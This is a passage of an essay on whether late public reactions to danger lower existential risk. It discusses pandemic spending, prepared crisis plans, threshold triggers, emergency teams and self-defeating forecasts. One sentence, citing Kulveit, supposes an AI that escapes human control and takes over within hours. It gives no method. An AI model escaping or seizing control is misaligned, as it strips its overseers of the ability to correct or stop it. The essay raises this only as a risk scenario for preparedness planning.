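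They propose a ten-year programme that includes better detection of pathogens, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if the whole benefit came only after ten years and were discounted by 7 percent a year, it would be worth $646 billion. The estimate excludes people in other countries, and most of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

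The 0.1-point estimate is a judgement. On these figures, the programme must lower the risk by about 0.06 points to break even. That is a thirtieth of the risk if Ord's figure is right, but a third if the true risk is ten times lower.

By MacAskill's standard, something has already gone wildly wrong. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI when they made their calculation. They say spending is this low because a global catastrophe is hard to imagine, and because anyone who works to prevent one bears much of the cost and gets little of the benefit.

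People can underspend before a crisis and spend freely during it without changing how much they value their lives, because their estimate of the risk has risen. Suppose a programme would halve someone's risk of death, and they value their life at $10 million. The programme is worth $500 to them if they believe the risk is 0.01 percent, and $100,000 if they come to believe it is 2 percent. But by then the money may buy much less, just as no sum spent in March 2020 could have produced a tested vaccine by April.

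MacAskill's argument shows that people have a strong reason to act, but not that they will act in time. In 2025 he said he did not expect governments to spend anything like these amounts. But he expected the "latent desire" for safety to have more influence as signs of danger accumulated. He noted that others expect the world to be almost totally unprepared.

### How far to lower an estimate

The MNM effect should lower risk estimates for some threats much more than for others. Kulveit (2022), in *Hinges and crises*, suggests that lessons from COVID-19 apply best to a crisis that unfolds over weeks or years, is at least partly visible, involves the public and leaves governments able to act. They apply poorly to an AI that escapes and takes over within hours.

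Suppose that without late reactions, threats would have a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that half of this risk comes from threats too fast or too well hidden for a late reaction. If late reactions remove four fifths of the other half, the total risk falls to 5 + 1 = 6 percent, and five sixths of it comes from the fast or hidden threats. Someone who believes in the effect should therefore worry somewhat less overall, but spend a larger share of their effort on those threats.

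Forecasters can also count the reaction twice. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put total existential risk over the next century at one in six, but he had already assumed that humanity would begin to take the risks more seriously. Without that change, he would have said about one in three. Lowering Ord's figure because people will react is therefore justified only if they react more strongly than he assumed.

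### Plans ready for a crisis

Governments that act only when frightened will have little time to design a policy. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw it as his job to keep ideas available until politicians needed them. In the model that the political scientist John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics change, and advocates then have a short time to attach their proposal to it.

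A prepared plan lets governments use the strength of the reaction before it fades. The United States had such a plan in the 2008 financial crisis. That April, two Treasury officials wrote a memo called "Break the Glass", which described how the government could buy $500 billion of troubled assets from banks. When Lehman Brothers failed five months later, the Treasury based its $700 billion rescue on the idea. It then spent much of the money on bank shares, which the memo had listed as an alternative.

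A plan for the wrong disaster may be worse than no plan. Britain's detailed plan for pandemic influenza assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did. The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners would probably do better to prepare measures that would help in many emergencies, such as a way to pay people who have to stay at home.

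### Earlier warning and agreed triggers

Better monitoring shortens the time people need to notice a danger. In spring 2020, Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the coronavirus in sewage sludge in New Haven, Connecticut. The amount of virus rose and fell six to eight days before the published case counts, but only one to four days before hospital admissions. Shulman and Thornley recommend a network that would monitor wastewater for any unusual biological agent, so that it could detect diseases nobody had thought to test for.

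Britain wasted February 2020 in its response to Covid-19, although ministers had plenty of warning. Governments can agree faster if they decide in advance what they will do when a measurement passes a certain level. The space agencies that responded to asteroid 2024 YR4 had such a rule, but their response cost little, so it was an easy test of the rule.

In March 2021 Germany's federal and state leaders agreed to reimpose restrictions wherever weekly infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days. Several states passed the limit but did not apply the rule. In April parliament made the rule binding, and infections soon fell, though vaccination and warmer weather may explain much of the fall. A rule that triggers action at a set threshold seems to need legal force when the action would be unpopular.

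A trigger set in advance has to measure the right thing. In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds, which would release money for poor countries once an outbreak met certain conditions, including that at least 12 weeks had passed since it began. The bonds paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because too few people had died in any neighbouring country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, when the disease had reached almost every country.

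### Slowing the threat

Some measures make the delay less harmful without shortening it. If a permanent measure, such as better ventilation, lengthened a danger's doubling time from three days to six, the danger would grow only 11-fold during a 21-day delay, instead of 128-fold.

The same idea applies to nuclear weapons. Missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so a president who wants to launch before they land has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Shulman and Thornley repeat Ord's recommendation that the United States stop keeping its land-based missiles on alert for such a launch. Officials would then have longer to discover a false alarm. But a threat that grows more slowly may frighten people less, so they may let some of the extra time pass before acting.

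### Emergency teams

Kulveit observes that people who work on existential risk mostly do projects that take years, such as writing books or building a research field. Few of them have practised making decisions within days. *Case for emergency response teams* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) proposes a reserve of 30 to 50 experts and managers who could switch to a crisis at two days' notice. They would train together for one or two weeks a year. A small permanent staff would watch for danger, and a dormant organisation would already have the money and legal status to hire people.

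Such a team would shorten the time between noticing a danger and acting on it. The evidence comes mainly from the founders' experience with Epidemic Forecasting, a group they set up during the pandemic. They report that it worked only because the core members already knew one another, and that it was often shorter of project managers than of researchers. Later in 2022 the new team had seed funding and about 50 candidate reservists, but it has no comparable record in a crisis.

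British medical researchers provide better evidence that dormant preparations can work. Years before COVID-19, they had designed a study of patients with any dangerous new infection and had it approved. They activated it on 17 January 2020, before Britain had a confirmed case, and by May they had published data on more than 20,000 hospital patients. However, researchers and reservists can only make better advice available sooner to the people who have the power to order a lockdown.

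### Measures adopted in fear

A strong reaction can do harm. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine flu. The American government feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people that autumn. No epidemic followed, and the vaccine gave roughly one recipient in 100,000 a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Barnett fears that hasty AI rules would lead to similar mistakes. Advance plans reduce this danger if they have been tested, but they also make it easier to act on a false alarm.

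Emergency measures can also outlast the emergency. Kulveit and Leech note that the effects of a crisis often persist for decades, such as wearing face masks in countries that had SARS and taking off shoes at airports. American airports kept the shoe rule until July 2025, more than 23 years after a man tried to blow up an aircraft with a bomb in his shoe. When a measure is good, it is useful for it to persist because the reaction itself is brief.

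Emergency measures that outlast the emergency are more worrying when they give a government new powers. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates sometimes work better. In Britain, many of the emergency powers in the Coronavirus Act ended in March 2022. Legislators can set the expiry date and the conditions for renewal when they draft a plan, before a crisis frightens people.

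Belief in the MNM effect could itself become dangerous. If governments expect a late reaction to save them, they may prepare even less.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how people's reactions to forecasts undermine them. A forecast of high risk prompts people to act, which lowers the risk, while a forecast of low risk leads them to relax, which raises it.

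An accurate forecast may still exist. Suppose that the true chance of a disaster is

40% − 0.6 × announced chance

If the forecaster announces 40 percent, people take precautions and the true chance falls to 16 percent. If the forecaster then announces 16 percent, the true chance rises to about 30 percent. But if the forecaster announces 25 percent, the true chance is 40 − 15 = 25 percent. This is a fixed point, a value that the formula leaves unchanged. A commenter under the post points out that at least one fixed point always exists if the true chance changes smoothly with the announced one.

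If Martin is right about sudden changes in attitude, the true chance of catastrophe may change abruptly as the announced chance rises. Suppose a government acts only when the announced chance is at least 20 percent, and acting cuts the risk from 40 percent to 5 percent. Then every forecast below 20 percent is too low, and every other forecast is too high. Real populations probably fall between this abrupt change and a smooth one, because people and governments do not all become alarmed at the same level.

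The post recommends conditional forecasts, which avoid the problem. In the last example, the forecaster can say that the risk is 40 percent if the government does nothing and 5 percent if it acts. Both statements remain true whatever the government does in response. Together they also show that acting would cut the risk by 35 percentage points, which an unconditional forecast would not show.

Conditional forecasts also have drawbacks. Only one of the two conditions can come true, so nobody can check the other forecast directly. Governments are also more likely to act when a danger looks severe, so disasters may follow action more often than inaction even when the action helps. A forecaster therefore has to estimate what each choice would lead to in the same situation. These forecasts may also frighten people less, since anyone can assume that somebody else will act.

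### Whether smaller disasters help

Some people concerned about existential risk have suggested that a disaster humanity survives could do more good than harm if it leads people to prevent a worse one. They mean that preventing certain smaller disasters, such as an influenza pandemic, should perhaps have a lower priority, not that anyone should cause them.

COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, or roughly 0.19 percent of the world's population. If only people alive today count, the pandemic would have had to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.19 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. If future generations also count, a much smaller reduction would be enough, so the argument depends heavily on how much weight one gives them.

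Critics find it callous to let people die so that others will learn a lesson. Many moral views forbid this even when the expected benefits outweigh the harm, and here the deaths are certain while the benefits are speculative. The public would also have good reason to distrust experts who reasoned this way, and experts need the public's trust in a crisis.

Disasters sometimes lead to lasting protection. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, and another killed about 140,000 in 1991. The country built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings, and in 2007 a cyclone of similar strength killed fewer than 5,000. But Bangladesh has frequent cyclones, so people are often reminded of the danger and can see whether the shelters work.

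Societies have a worse record of staying prepared for rarer disasters. The Uehiro Centre's *Pandemic Ethics* (2020) points out that the 1918 influenza was largely forgotten, perhaps because its victims died in private homes and nobody built them monuments. After SARS, most people outside epidemiology lost interest, and China's live animal markets stayed open although even student textbooks mentioned the risk of another outbreak. Preparedness has already declined since COVID-19.

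A smaller disaster can also make a larger one more likely. The First World War helped to cause the Second, and a surge of research on dangerous viruses after a pandemic could lead to more laboratory accidents. Governments can get some of the benefits of a smaller disaster without the deaths, by running exercises or persuading the few experts and officials who make the decisions. But exercises are easier to ignore than real disasters. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain had still not carried out many of the recommendations from its 2016 pandemic exercise.
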